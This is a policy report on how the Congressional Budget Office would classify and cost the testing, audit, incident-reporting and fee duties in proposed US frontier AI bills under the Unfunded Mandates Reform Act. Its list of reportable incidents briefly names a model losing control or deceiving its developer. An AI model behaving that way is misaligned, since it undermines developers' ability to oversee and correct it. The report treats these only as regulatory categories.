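# Estimating the Cost of Mandatory Frontier AI Safety Evaluations under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act

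## What the Act requires and why it matters for AI bills

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 (UMRA) is a United States federal law about the costs that Congress imposes on state, local and tribal governments and on the private sector. An obligation on one of those governments is called an intergovernmental mandate, and an obligation on private persons or firms is called a private-sector mandate. When a congressional committee approves a bill that contains either kind, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that writes cost estimates for Congress, must judge whether complying would cost more than a set amount a year.

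In the 2025–2026 Congress, members introduced bills that would require the few companies building the most capable AI systems to test them for dangerous abilities, pay outsiders to check their work and tell the government when something goes wrong. If a committee approves one of these bills, CBO will have to review it under UMRA. The UMRA procedure developed around duties such as paying a minimum wage, and the question is whether it can produce a credible cost estimate for testing and auditing frontier AI.

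### A law for states and cities

The complaints that led to UMRA came mainly from governors and mayors. Before the 1970s the federal government had mostly used grants to pay states and cities to carry out its aims. It then relied increasingly on orders backed by penalties, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021). Amendments to the drinking water law in 1986 were estimated to cost state and local governments $2 billion to $3 billion. Edward Koch, who had voted for many such laws as a congressman, complained of "the mandate millstone" in 1980 as mayor of New York. States and cities had "gotten less of the Federal carrot and more of the Federal stick", according to the Senate report on the 1995 bill, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023).

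On October 27, 1993, local officials across the country held a National Unfunded Mandates Day and released a study estimating that federal mandates cost cities $6.5 billion a year and counties $4.8 billion. The estimates were weak because the participating places were not a random sample and nobody had independently checked their figures. The day still worked politically. Newspaper articles on unfunded mandates rose from 22 in 1992 to 836 in 1994, and the study helped lead to a law meant to give Congress sound cost estimates.

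Business groups, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported the campaign and wanted similar relief for their members. In 1994, Senator Byron Dorgan amended a forerunner of UMRA to require CBO to analyze costs to the private sector too. Senator John Glenn added an exception that let CBO skip that analysis where it could not make a "reasonable estimate". The 1994 bill never came to a vote, but the 1995 Act includes versions of both provisions, and the exception matters a good deal for AI.

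Republicans won both houses that November and took up mandate reform at once. The final bill passed the Senate 91 to 9 and the House 394 to 28. President Clinton signed it on March 22, 1995, and the procedure for bills took effect the following January. The Act lists eight purposes, only three of which mention the private sector. Congress wanted to know what its bills would cost firms, but it kept the stronger protection for governments. That protection was a way to block costly unfunded mandates on the floor.

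### From committee vote to published statement

The procedure starts when an authorizing committee, which writes the laws that create and continue federal programs, votes to send a bill to the full House or Senate. The committee must then promptly give the bill to CBO and identify any mandates in it. In practice, CBO reads every approved bill for mandates itself without waiting for the committee to identify them, according to *CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, 1996-2000* (Gullo and Gordon 2001).

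A private-sector mandate is mainly an "enforceable duty", which Congress did not define. CBO interprets the phrase to cover anything a bill would require or prohibit. *CBO Explains Its Principles for Identifying Mandates in Legislation* uses the federal minimum wage as its example. Employers must pay at least a certain amount an hour, and the cost of the mandate is the additional pay. CBO's review of its 2013 work (2014) mentions safety and environmental standards, bans on a business activity and compulsory fees.

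CBO next adds up the direct cost of all the private-sector mandates in the bill. Direct cost is roughly what firms must spend or give up to comply, beyond what they would have spent anyway. The total covers every affected firm and every duty, so an audit requirement and a reporting requirement in the same bill count together. CBO then compares the yearly totals with the annual threshold. If the cost is below the threshold, CBO only has to say so and briefly explain why. If the cost meets or exceeds the threshold, CBO must give a dollar estimate and the basis for it. If CBO finds that no reasonable estimate is feasible, it must instead say so and give its reasons.

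The statement goes to the committee, which publishes it in its report on the bill. If the statement is not in the report, or the bill will reach the floor before the report is out, the committee must publish the statement or a summary in the *Congressional Record* before the debate.

One AI bill has already gone through these steps. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against foreign entities that illicitly copy American AI models, and CBO issued its estimate on May 28. The summary table in CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) marks the private-sector mandate as "Yes, Under Threshold". The bill would lead to new sanctions, which would require American firms to monitor and block dealings with the sanctioned parties and cause some firms to lose business. Because this would affect few people or firms, CBO judged the cost to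 be well below the threshold and gave no figure for it. The case is a poor test of the procedure, though, because sanctions compliance is a long-standing kind of duty and nothing in the bill would require an AI company to test a model or hire an auditor.

CBO does this work routinely. It published 779 cost estimates in 2025 (CBO 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, CBO sent Congress 14,258 statements on private-sector mandates between 1996 and 2020, and found costs above the threshold in 456 of them, or about 3 percent.

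### The threshold and the five-year window

Congress set the private-sector threshold at $100 million, twice the threshold for governments, to be adjusted each year for inflation. The statute does not specify a price index. CBO calculates the adjusted amount by fiscal year. The private-sector threshold was $206 million in CBO's 2025 estimate for that year's budget reconciliation law, whose mandates exceeded the thresholds. For 2026 it is $214 million.

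| Year | Private-sector threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $100 million | UMRA |
| 2000 | $109 million | Gullo and Gordon |
| 2013 | $150 million | CBO (2014) |
| 2021 | $170 million | Congressional Research Service (2021) |
| 2023 | $198 million | Congressional Research Service (2023) |
| 2025 | $206 million | CBO (2025) |
| 2026 | $214 million | CBO (2026), on H.R. 8283 |

The threshold is adjusted for inflation but not for the size of the regulated industry, so a mandate can be large by UMRA's standard and still be small for the companies that bear it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, the minimum for the top tier of developer in the main bill discussed below, together they would spend about $16.7 billion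 a year. A bill could cost them 1.3 percent of that before it reached the threshold.

The comparison covers five fiscal years, starting with the year in which any mandate in the bill, or in a regulation needed to carry it out, takes effect. That may be well after the President signs the bill. A bill meets the threshold if its costs equal or exceed it in any one of the five years. A bill that cost firms nothing for four years and $400 million in the fifth would meet it, while a bill that cost them $150 million in each of the five, $750 million altogether, would not. Costs from the sixth year on don't count, although the chair or senior minority member of a committee can ask CBO for a study that covers later years. If many more companies start training models of this class in the 2030s, most of the cost of a law passed now could fall outside the five years.

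### Bills and benefits outside the procedure

Introducing a bill does not trigger the Act's requirements. This report's main example is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. As of September, the page listed no further action, so CBO had no duty to estimate the bill's costs. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

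CBO notes that a mandate may also reach a vote without a statement if the bill skips committee approval or if members add the mandate by amendment on the floor. Members can ask CBO to review a bill at other stages, and the House–Senate committees that settle final texts must seek a new statement "to the greatest extent practicable". Still, AI testing duties added to a larger bill by late amendment could easily come to a vote without an estimate.

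Under UMRA, CBO estimates a bill's costs but not its benefits. The committee has to assess the benefits in its own report, in words and, "if practicable", in numbers, including effects on health and safety. Two bills that cost the same to obey would get the same figure from CBO, even if only one of them averted a billion-dollar accident. As the agency explains in *CBO Describes Its Cost-Estimating Process*, it never makes recommendations, so it does not advise Congress on what to do with the figure.

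### The AI terms

The FRONTIER Act defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the count includes the original training and any later substantial modification. So a company that trained a chatbot model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then substantially modified it with another 3 × 10^25 would have a frontier model, though neither step alone would pass the threshold.

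An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a *pre-deployment evaluation* takes place before the model is released to the public. For example, testers might ask a new model how to make a biological weapon and record whether it gives help that is not already publicly available. The bills differ on who does the testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the larger developers would assess their own models against a published safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes much further. It would force developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

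An outside auditor has no stake in the company. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire one every year for a *compliance audit*, which checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. If the framework requires testing a model's hacking ability before every release, the auditor looks for records of those tests. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed *independent verification organization* (IVO) to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. A company that closely follows a poor framework could pass the audit but fail the IVO's review.

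An *incident report* is a developer's notice to the government that something has gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security if it discovered that an intruder had copied its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. It would also have to notify the Under Secretary if it lost control of a model.

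### Old procedure, new duties

The private-sector part of the procedure has barely changed since Congress wrote it. The legislative history in Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974* records one amendment to the section governing CBO's statements, a 1999 change that concerned federal programs run by the states. Most of the mandates reviewed under the procedure have been of familiar kinds. Gullo and Gordon list sixteen private-sector mandates enacted between 1996 and 2000 that cost more than the threshold. Eight were taxes, three concerned health insurance, and the rest included a minimum wage increase and changes in milk pricing.

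Analysts can estimate the cost of duties like these by multiplying known quantities. For a minimum wage, they can look up how many people earn less than the new rate, how many hours those people work and how far their pay must rise. The cost of AI bills is easier to estimate in one respect, because with about five laboratories at the frontier, CBO should seldom struggle to tell whom a mandate would affect. Gullo and Gordon found that this problem sometimes kept CBO from producing an estimate.

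The content of the duty is harder to determine. CBO warned in a February 2025 primer, *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation*, that estimating is difficult when a bill leaves an agency broad discretion over how to carry it out. The FRONTIER Act leaves a great deal of discretion to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and IVO assessments. CBO would have to make its estimate before any of those rules existed. It would also have no IVO fees to look up, because no IVO can exist until the bill becomes law and the Under Secretary licenses one.

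## Which duties in the AI bills count as mandates

Before CBO can estimate the cost of an AI bill, it has to decide which of the bill's provisions are mandates. The statutory definition excludes a requirement or prohibition if it is a condition of federal assistance or arises "from participation in a voluntary Federal program", as reproduced in USLegal's *Federal Private Sector Mandate Law and Legal Definition*.

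If Congress offered AI companies free time on government supercomputers on the condition that they let the government test their models, the testing requirement would not be a mandate, even if the tests were expensive, because a company could avoid it by turning down the offer. If Congress instead ordered every large AI company to submit to the same tests, the requirement would be a mandate, even though the cost to a company could be the same.

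The definition also covers cuts to federal aid that helps firms comply with existing mandates, according to CBO's *Private-Sector Mandates in Federal Legislation*. That part matters little for the FRONTIER Act or S. 2938, since neither bill involves such aid.

The duty must also fall on someone outside the federal government. CBO describes mandates as generally requiring "a nonfederal entity" to act or to obey a prohibition. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Secretary of Energy to develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization". That duty is not a mandate because it would bind only the Secretary.

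### What CBO has found in AI bills

CBO has had few chances to apply this test to AI developers, because most of the AI bills that committees have approved assign work to an agency and require nothing of companies. For example, CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) covers a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would write voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI systems. CBO expected the work to occupy one employee and found no mandate. It also found no mandate in a bill for yearly government reports on terrorists' use of generative AI (*H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, 2025).

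Two bills about nearly the same activity can differ in whether they impose a mandate, depending on whether the duty is voluntary. In *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), CBO found no mandate in a voluntary process for companies to report AI security incidents. The FRONTIER Act would clearly impose a mandate, because it would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

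The closest precedent for the FRONTIER Act is S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), a table of short estimates, includes seven AI bills, and CBO found mandates only in S. 3312. The bill would have required organizations running "critical-impact" AI systems to certify that they complied with new federal standards for testing and evaluation. It would also have required companies to report to the Commerce Department on their use of AI and their risk management, and online platforms to disclose AI-generated content.

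CBO counted the AI testing and reporting duties as mandates. It expected the added cost of the reporting and disclosure to be small, but it could not determine whether the cost of certification would exceed the threshold, then $200 million, because the Commerce Department had not yet released the standards.

| Bill | Date of CBO estimate | Main provision | Private-sector mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
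| H.R. 9466 | October 2024 | Voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI | No |
| H.R. 9720 | October 2024 | Process for voluntary reporting of AI security incidents | No |
| S. 3162 | December 2024 | Government pilot program to test AI systems for vulnerabilities | No |
| S. 4769 | December 2024 | Voluntary guidelines for internal and external evaluations | No |
| S. 3312 | December 2024 | Certified compliance with federal testing standards; reporting; disclosure | Yes, cost could not be determined |
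| H.R. 9497 | December 2024 | AI center at NIST | No |
| H.R. 1736 | October 2025 | Yearly government report on AI and terrorism | No |
| H.R. 3447 | May 2026 | Security mechanisms for exported AI chips | Yes, under threshold |
| H.R. 8283 | May 2026 | Sanctions on foreign entities that copy American models | Yes, under threshold |

The finding on H.R. 9497 comes from LegiStorm's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), which includes CBO's summary.

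CBO's classifications are not always predictable. The December 2024 table also covers the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would ban publishing intimate images without the subject's consent and make online platforms remove them on request. These provisions look like a prohibition and a required action, which CBO usually counts as mandates, but CBO found no mandate and gave no reason. An exclusion might explain the result, but none obviously fits.

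### Exclusions and national security

Some provisions escape review even though they impose enforceable duties. The United States Code's *Exclusions* (2024) section lists seven groups of them. UMRA does not apply to provisions that:

- enforce individuals' constitutional rights;
- establish or enforce rights against discrimination, such as by race, sex, age or disability;
- require accounting and auditing procedures for federal grants or other federal money or property;
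- provide emergency aid that a state, local or tribal government has asked for;
- are necessary for national security or for ratifying or carrying out treaties;
- count as emergency legislation because both the President and Congress have designated them so;
- relate to Social Security's old-age, survivors and disability insurance.

The auditing exclusion concerns only federal money and property, so it does not cover the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits. The discrimination exclusion could apply to a different sort of AI bill, such as one that required developers to test hiring software for racial bias. The emergency exclusion could matter if Congress rushed to pass AI controls after a disaster. CBO would not review the controls for mandates if both Congress and the President designated them as an emergency.

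The national security exclusion is the most plausible way for a frontier AI bill to escape review. The FRONTIER Act is partly about models that could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. S. 2938 opens with a statement that AI poses risks to national security, and it would create a partly classified testing program. Unlike the emergency exclusion, the national security exclusion doesn't require a designation by the President and Congress. It depends on whether a provision is "necessary", and in practice CBO presumably decides that, since it writes the statement.

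CBO's recent work suggests that it doesn't apply the exclusion to everything related to security. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) covers a bill meant to keep advanced AI chips from foreign adversaries, and places the bill's federal costs in the national defense part of the budget. CBO still reviewed the bill for mandates and found one. It did the same with H.R. 8283, the model theft bill, whose costs it assigned to national defense and international affairs. Given these reviews, it would be odd for CBO to exclude a yearly audit of whether an AI company follows its own safety policy.

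This evidence is limited because CBO did not discuss the exclusion in either estimate. The mandates it found were also cheap, so applying the exclusion would have changed the estimated costs little. CBO could decide differently about a more expensive provision more closely tied to defense.

The exclusion also applies to individual provisions, so CBO might exclude the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which would let the government halt work on a dangerous model, and still review the audits, reports and fees. The review would then omit what could be the most expensive part of the bill for a company that received an order. Sponsors who wanted to avoid an estimate could add findings that every section is necessary for national security, but the exclusion would not require CBO to agree.

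### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The sponsors' text misprints the computing limit as "10 × 26", or 260 operations, which a phone can do in less than a millionth of a second. The sponsors evidently meant 10^26, the limit in S. 2938, and CBO would surely read it that way.

A developer is *large* if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It is *very large* if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, because a developer must meet both thresholds to move up. On the first day of each month, developers would have to check which tier they are in. Duties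 accumulate across the three tiers, so a very large developer has all of them.

| Who must comply | Duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | At or before release |
| Every frontier developer | Report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has happened |
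| Large and very large | Publish a safety framework and follow it | From one year after enactment, with a review each year |
| Large and very large | Hire an outside auditor for a compliance audit | From one year after enactment, then yearly |
| Large and very large | Register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee | From one year after enactment, with yearly renewal |
| Large and very large | Send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule |
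| Very large | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment | Within one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client |
| Very large | Receive and publish the IVO's assessment reports | At least every six months |
| Very large | Reply in writing to the IVO's recommended corrective actions | Within 14 days of each report |

A company that enters a tier later would have to meet the framework, audit, registration and IVO requirements within 90 days or by the general deadline, whichever is later.

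The deadlines affect how much of the cost falls within CBO's five-year window. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the window would open in fiscal year 2027, because the transparency reports have no delayed start, and close on September 30, 2031. Large developers would need a framework, an auditor and a registration by July 1, 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first available IVO on April 1, 2028, very large developers would have until April 1, 2029 to hire one. The window would include only two and a half years of compulsory IVO work.

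Most of the duties in the table are easy to classify as mandates because they require the developer to act and carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A few need more explanation.

The bill would require testing mainly through the framework, and no section lists particular tests. Large developers would have to explain how they determine whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use the results to decide on release. They would then have to "implement" and "comply with" the framework. A company can now drop a promise to test its models for hacking ability whenever it likes, but once that promise was in a framework under the FRONTIER Act, breaking it could bring a fine. So CBO would be right to treat the tests as part of the mandate, even though the company had chosen many of them itself.

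A frontier developer below the large tier would have to publish a transparency report, which covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any risk assessments made under a framework. But the bill would not require it to write a framework or perform a risk assessment. The testing mandate therefore applies only to the upper two tiers.

Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights, tampering with the weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

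The registration fee would also count. The Under Secretary would set it high enough to cover the cost of running the registry. In the December 2024 table, CBO considered a bill on space debris that might lead the Federal Communications Commission to raise its annual fees. CBO treated the increase as an added cost of an existing private-sector mandate.

The IVOs would have many duties, including staying independent of the AI industry and warning the government of imminent danger. These probably wouldn't be mandates, because an organization that applied for an IVO license would be joining a voluntary federal program. CBO's estimate should still include the cost of these duties, since the IVOs would recover it through fees that the very large developers would have to pay.

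The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending limits by regulation but could not lower them. Rulemaking could therefore free some companies from the mandates, but new companies would be covered only if they grew enough to reach a tier's limits.

### Corrective action and emergency orders

It is less clear whether very large developers would have to carry out the IVO's recommendations. If an IVO finds that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak and recommends that it delay a release and build better ones, the company must describe within 14 days the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take." The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that action is enough. The company must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

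All of these reporting duties are mandates, but the FRONTIER Act does not plainly require the company to build the better safeguards. One licensing provision even covers the case where a developer does not build them. If a model turns out to be unsafe, the IVO can keep its license by showing that it recommended an adequate fix and that the developer did not implement it.

Other language suggests a duty to act. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations", and the Under Secretary's rules must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action". The best reading is that the bill would require a reply at once and let the Under Secretary decide when a company must act. A reply might take a few employees a few days, while new safeguards could take months of engineering. CBO would have to decide whether to include the cost of a duty that might appear only in later rules.

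Emergency orders raise a similar question. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use if any of these presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

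No developer would have to stop anything on the day the bill became law. CBO's estimate for the model theft bill suggests that CBO would still count the Secretary's new power as a mandate, even before the Secretary used it. In that estimate, CBO found that the model theft bill would impose a mandate "by expanding the scope of authority" to regulate dealings between Americans and sanctioned foreigners.

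The comparison is imperfect because the model theft bill would routinely lead to sanctions, while the Secretary of Commerce might never issue an emergency order. But this difference affects the likely cost more than the classification. An order to stop using a model is a prohibition with heavy penalties, so CBO would probably list it as a mandate.

### State laws and the right to sue

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their powers over matters such as the protection of minors and their own purchases of AI systems.

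CBO treats such a preemption of state law as an intergovernmental mandate because it prohibits state governments from doing something. CBO (2026) applied this rule to H.R. 2571, which would override state laws that stop certain group health plans from insuring themselves against unexpectedly high claims. It estimated that the cost would not exceed the 2026 threshold for governments, $107 million. Preemptions rarely add to states' costs, as CBO has noted elsewhere, since obeying one usually means not enforcing a law. CBO would probably treat the AI preemption the same way.

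Preemption would relieve developers of duties under state AI laws. How much they would save depends on which of those laws already bind them, which is a question for the baseline. The bill would also let state attorneys general who opt in receive incident and assessment reports and sue developers for violations. Because opting in is voluntary, this part imposes nothing on the states.

The bill's legal immunity for IVOs is harder to classify. Suppose an IVO carelessly approved a developer's safeguards and the model then helped someone release a virus that killed 200 people. The victims' families could not sue the IVO for carelessness. They could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity covers only the IVO, so the families could still try to sue the developer.

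CBO counts taking away a right to sue as a mandate, though it doesn't look much like a duty. *S. 2934, Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act of 2025* (2026) concerns a bill that would stop companies from using American courts to enforce certain foreign judgments connected with sanctions. CBO found that the bill would impose a private-sector mandate on the companies that would lose their claims. The cost would be the value of the awards and settlements they would otherwise have received. CBO had no information on that value, so it could not determine whether the cost would exceed the threshold.

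On this precedent, the FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed IVOs is a mandate on people who might be harmed by an AI catastrophe. Its cost depends on the baseline CBO uses. In the estimate for S. 2934, the cost was what claimants would have won "in the absence of the legislation". Without the FRONTIER Act there would be no licensed IVOs to sue, so by that comparison the immunity costs little or nothing.

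CBO could instead compare the bill with the same bill without the immunity clause. The cost would then be the damages that careless IVOs would have paid after a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody could credibly estimate those damages for the next five years. The first comparison is closer to CBO's wording and makes more sense, since the same law would create both the IVOs and their immunity.

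The choice could affect the statement on the whole bill, because the threshold applies to the total. If the audits and tests cost $100 million a year and CBO found that the immunity imposed a cost it could not estimate, it might be unable to say whether the total exceeded $214 million. If the audits and tests alone cost $300 million, the bill would exceed the threshold with or without the immunity.

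### Government testing under S. 2938

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, has fewer provisions, and its central duty is easier to classify. The Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment, and every developer of an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its system. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act's main penalty provisions.

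S. 2938 would also reach more companies because it has no revenue or spending threshold and its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce. A small company that heavily reworked a free, downloadable model trained above the limit would have to join the program.

The exception for voluntary federal programs does not cover the bill, even though it uses the word "program", because a developer could stay out only by having no such system. The bill also requires developers to hand over information, and CBO has counted a similar duty as a mandate before. The chip bill required companies in the chip supply chain to provide information to the government when asked. CBO judged the cost to be below the threshold because it expected the information to be readily available. An AI company also has its model weights readily available,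 but it may have much more to lose by sharing them.

A supporter of S. 2938 could cite part of the chip estimate to argue that the bill imposes no testing mandate. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a government license, and the law does not presume that they will get one, so CBO decided that new conditions for obtaining the license were not mandates. The supporter could say that the tests in S. 2938 are likewise just a condition of releasing a model.

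The argument fails because developers do not currently need a federal license to release a model in the United States. S. 2938 would take away that freedom, while the chip bill would add conditions to a permission the government could already refuse. The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement is a mandate for the same reason, since a large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without registering.

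Safety tests required for exports might not count as mandates. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic models, including Fable 5, and fully rescinded them at the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The department reserved the right to reconsider. If it required export licenses for frontier models again and Congress then made safety tests a condition of those licenses, CBO could treat the tests as it treated the chip security mechanisms and count none of the companies' testing costs as mandate costs.

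S. 2938 would require a developer to take part in the department's testing and supply the materials, and the department would give the developer a report on the risks. The bill sets no passing score and no deadline for the department to finish its tests. It is unclear whether a developer that had handed over its model could release it while testing continued. The answer doesn't affect whether the bill imposes a mandate, but it does affect how much waiting would cost the developer.

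### Where the bills stand

These classifications are predictions based on CBO's other estimates. In September 2026, LegiScan still showed the FRONTIER Act in committee. The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced.

The FRONTIER Act's text could also become part of a larger bill. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Tech Policy Press reported. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long. If a committee approved the testing and auditing duties within a broader bill, CBO would add their cost to that of the bill's other private-sector mandates, and the total could exceed the threshold even if the cost of the FRONTIER Act alone would not.

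If sponsors reintroduce either bill after this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will get a new number and go back to committee. CBO's duty to write a statement will then depend on a new committee vote.

S. 3312 shows how little time this can leave. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, and CBO issued its short estimate on December 6. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on December 18 without a written report. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists no action after the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day. The Congress ended 16 days later, and the bill lapsed before the Commerce Department had written the testing standards that CBO needed to estimate its cost.

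## Which costs are counted, and against what baseline

A bill's direct cost excludes the baseline, which is what companies would have spent anyway, so it can be much smaller than their total spending on the required work. The baseline is unusually important for frontier AI because the largest developers already test their models and publish safety policies, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require much of the same work.

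### The definition, clause by clause

For private-sector mandates, the definition in title 2, section 658 of the U.S. Code begins with the total that the private sector "will be required to spend in order to comply". The private sector means people and organizations in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a French company with no American office might have to report incidents to the Under Secretary if it offered a frontier model to Americans. Its costs would fall outside CBO's total.

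CBO assigns a compliance expense to the company that must comply, even if the company passes it on to customers, workers or shareholders. If AI companies raised their prices because of audits, CBO would count the cost of the audits but not a hospital's higher bill for AI software. CBO also leaves out effects on employment and economic growth. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2021 bill would have added "reasonably foreseeable" indirect costs to those counted under UMRA. The House had passed similar bills in four successive Congresses from 2011 to 2018, but none became law.

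The statute requires CBO to assume that firms "will take all reasonable steps necessary to mitigate the costs". Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to assess each model's dangerous abilities, publish the results and let an auditor check whether it had followed its framework. One set of tests could serve all three purposes, so CBO should count the cost of only one set.

CBO must also assume that firms follow the standards of recognized professional or trade associations, and it leaves the cost of meeting existing professional standards out of its estimates. Frontier AI has few settled standards so far. But if the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several large developers founded in 2023, adopted a firm standard for testing, CBO might treat those tests as part of the baseline. The industry could then lower CBO's estimate of a testing law's cost by setting its own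 standards first.

The baseline clause excludes what firms would spend to comply with federal, state, local and tribal laws in effect when Congress adopts the mandate, and what they would spend on "private-sector business or other activities" in effect at that time. Both exclusions apply only to "the same activity" as the mandate, so a company can't offset the cost of a safety audit with its spending on chip design.

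In its summaries of the baseline, CBO lists laws, regulations and professional standards but not business practice. Gullo and Gordon also omitted business practice in 2001. If CBO really ignored it, CBO would count voluntary safety testing as a new cost, and its estimates for AI bills would be much higher.

The baseline probably includes testing that developers already do voluntarily, since CBO's minimum wage example treats voluntary wages that way. Suppose an employer pays $12 an hour where the legal minimum is $7.25, and Congress raises the minimum to $15. CBO would count the additional $3 an hour, not the full $7.75 increase in the minimum, because the employer was already paying $4.75 more than the law required.

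The last clause subtracts savings that come from complying with the mandate or from other changes that the same bill makes to federal law on the same activity. CBO describes compliance savings as savings to the company subject to the mandate. If better security lowered a developer's insurance premium, CBO could subtract the difference, but it would not subtract the $2 billion that a power company would have lost in a cyberattack that the same security prevented. The clause removes spending only "to the extent" that savings offset it, so savings can reduce a cost to zero but not below.

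### The formula

For one fiscal year, the definition comes to this:

**D = Σ(Cᵢ − Bᵢ) + F + L − S**

- **D** is the direct cost of the bill's private-sector mandates.
- **Cᵢ** is what firm *i* would have to spend on the required work if it complied efficiently.
- **Bᵢ** is the baseline, or what firm *i* would spend on the same work without the bill.
- **Σ** means adding up the differences for all the firms in the United States that the bill would bind.
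- **F** is the total of any fees that firms would have to pay the government.
- **L** is income that firms would lose because of a prohibition. The statute mentions lost revenue only for governments, but CBO counts it for firms too.
- **S** is any savings that the difference between C and B does not already include.

CBO would need to take the difference separately for each firm and activity and replace any negative result with zero. Suppose a bill requires testing that costs each firm $36 million a year. One firm already spends $50 million on such tests, and another spends $10 million. The bill costs the first firm nothing and the second $26 million. Adding the differences without replacing the negative one would give a total of $12 million, because the first firm's $14 million of extra spending would offset part of the second firm's cost.

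Under section 658g of the U.S. Code, the direct cost of a bill that amends an existing statute is the net increase in mandate costs under that statute, compared with leaving it unchanged. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and later extended IVO assessments to more developers, the second estimate would cover only the extension. A law that cost $200 million a year and an amendment that added another $200 million would each fall below the 2026 threshold of $214 million, although together they would cost $400 million a year.

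### Fees

Fees belong in the total because firms must pay them to comply, even though they buy no tests or audits. CBO's *S. 725, Enhancing First Response Act* (2025) covers a bill that would require the Federal Communications Commission to hold yearly hearings on disasters and report on network outages. CBO expected this work to cost the government about $1 million over 2025–2030. As in its estimate for the space debris bill, CBO treated any resulting increase in the commission's fees as a mandate cost, even though it would be far below the threshold.

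The FRONTIER Act's registration fee would be new, so all of it would count. It would probably be small, because it would pay only for the registry, not for licensing IVOs or reviewing incident reports. If the registry cost $1 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000 a year.

### What developers already do

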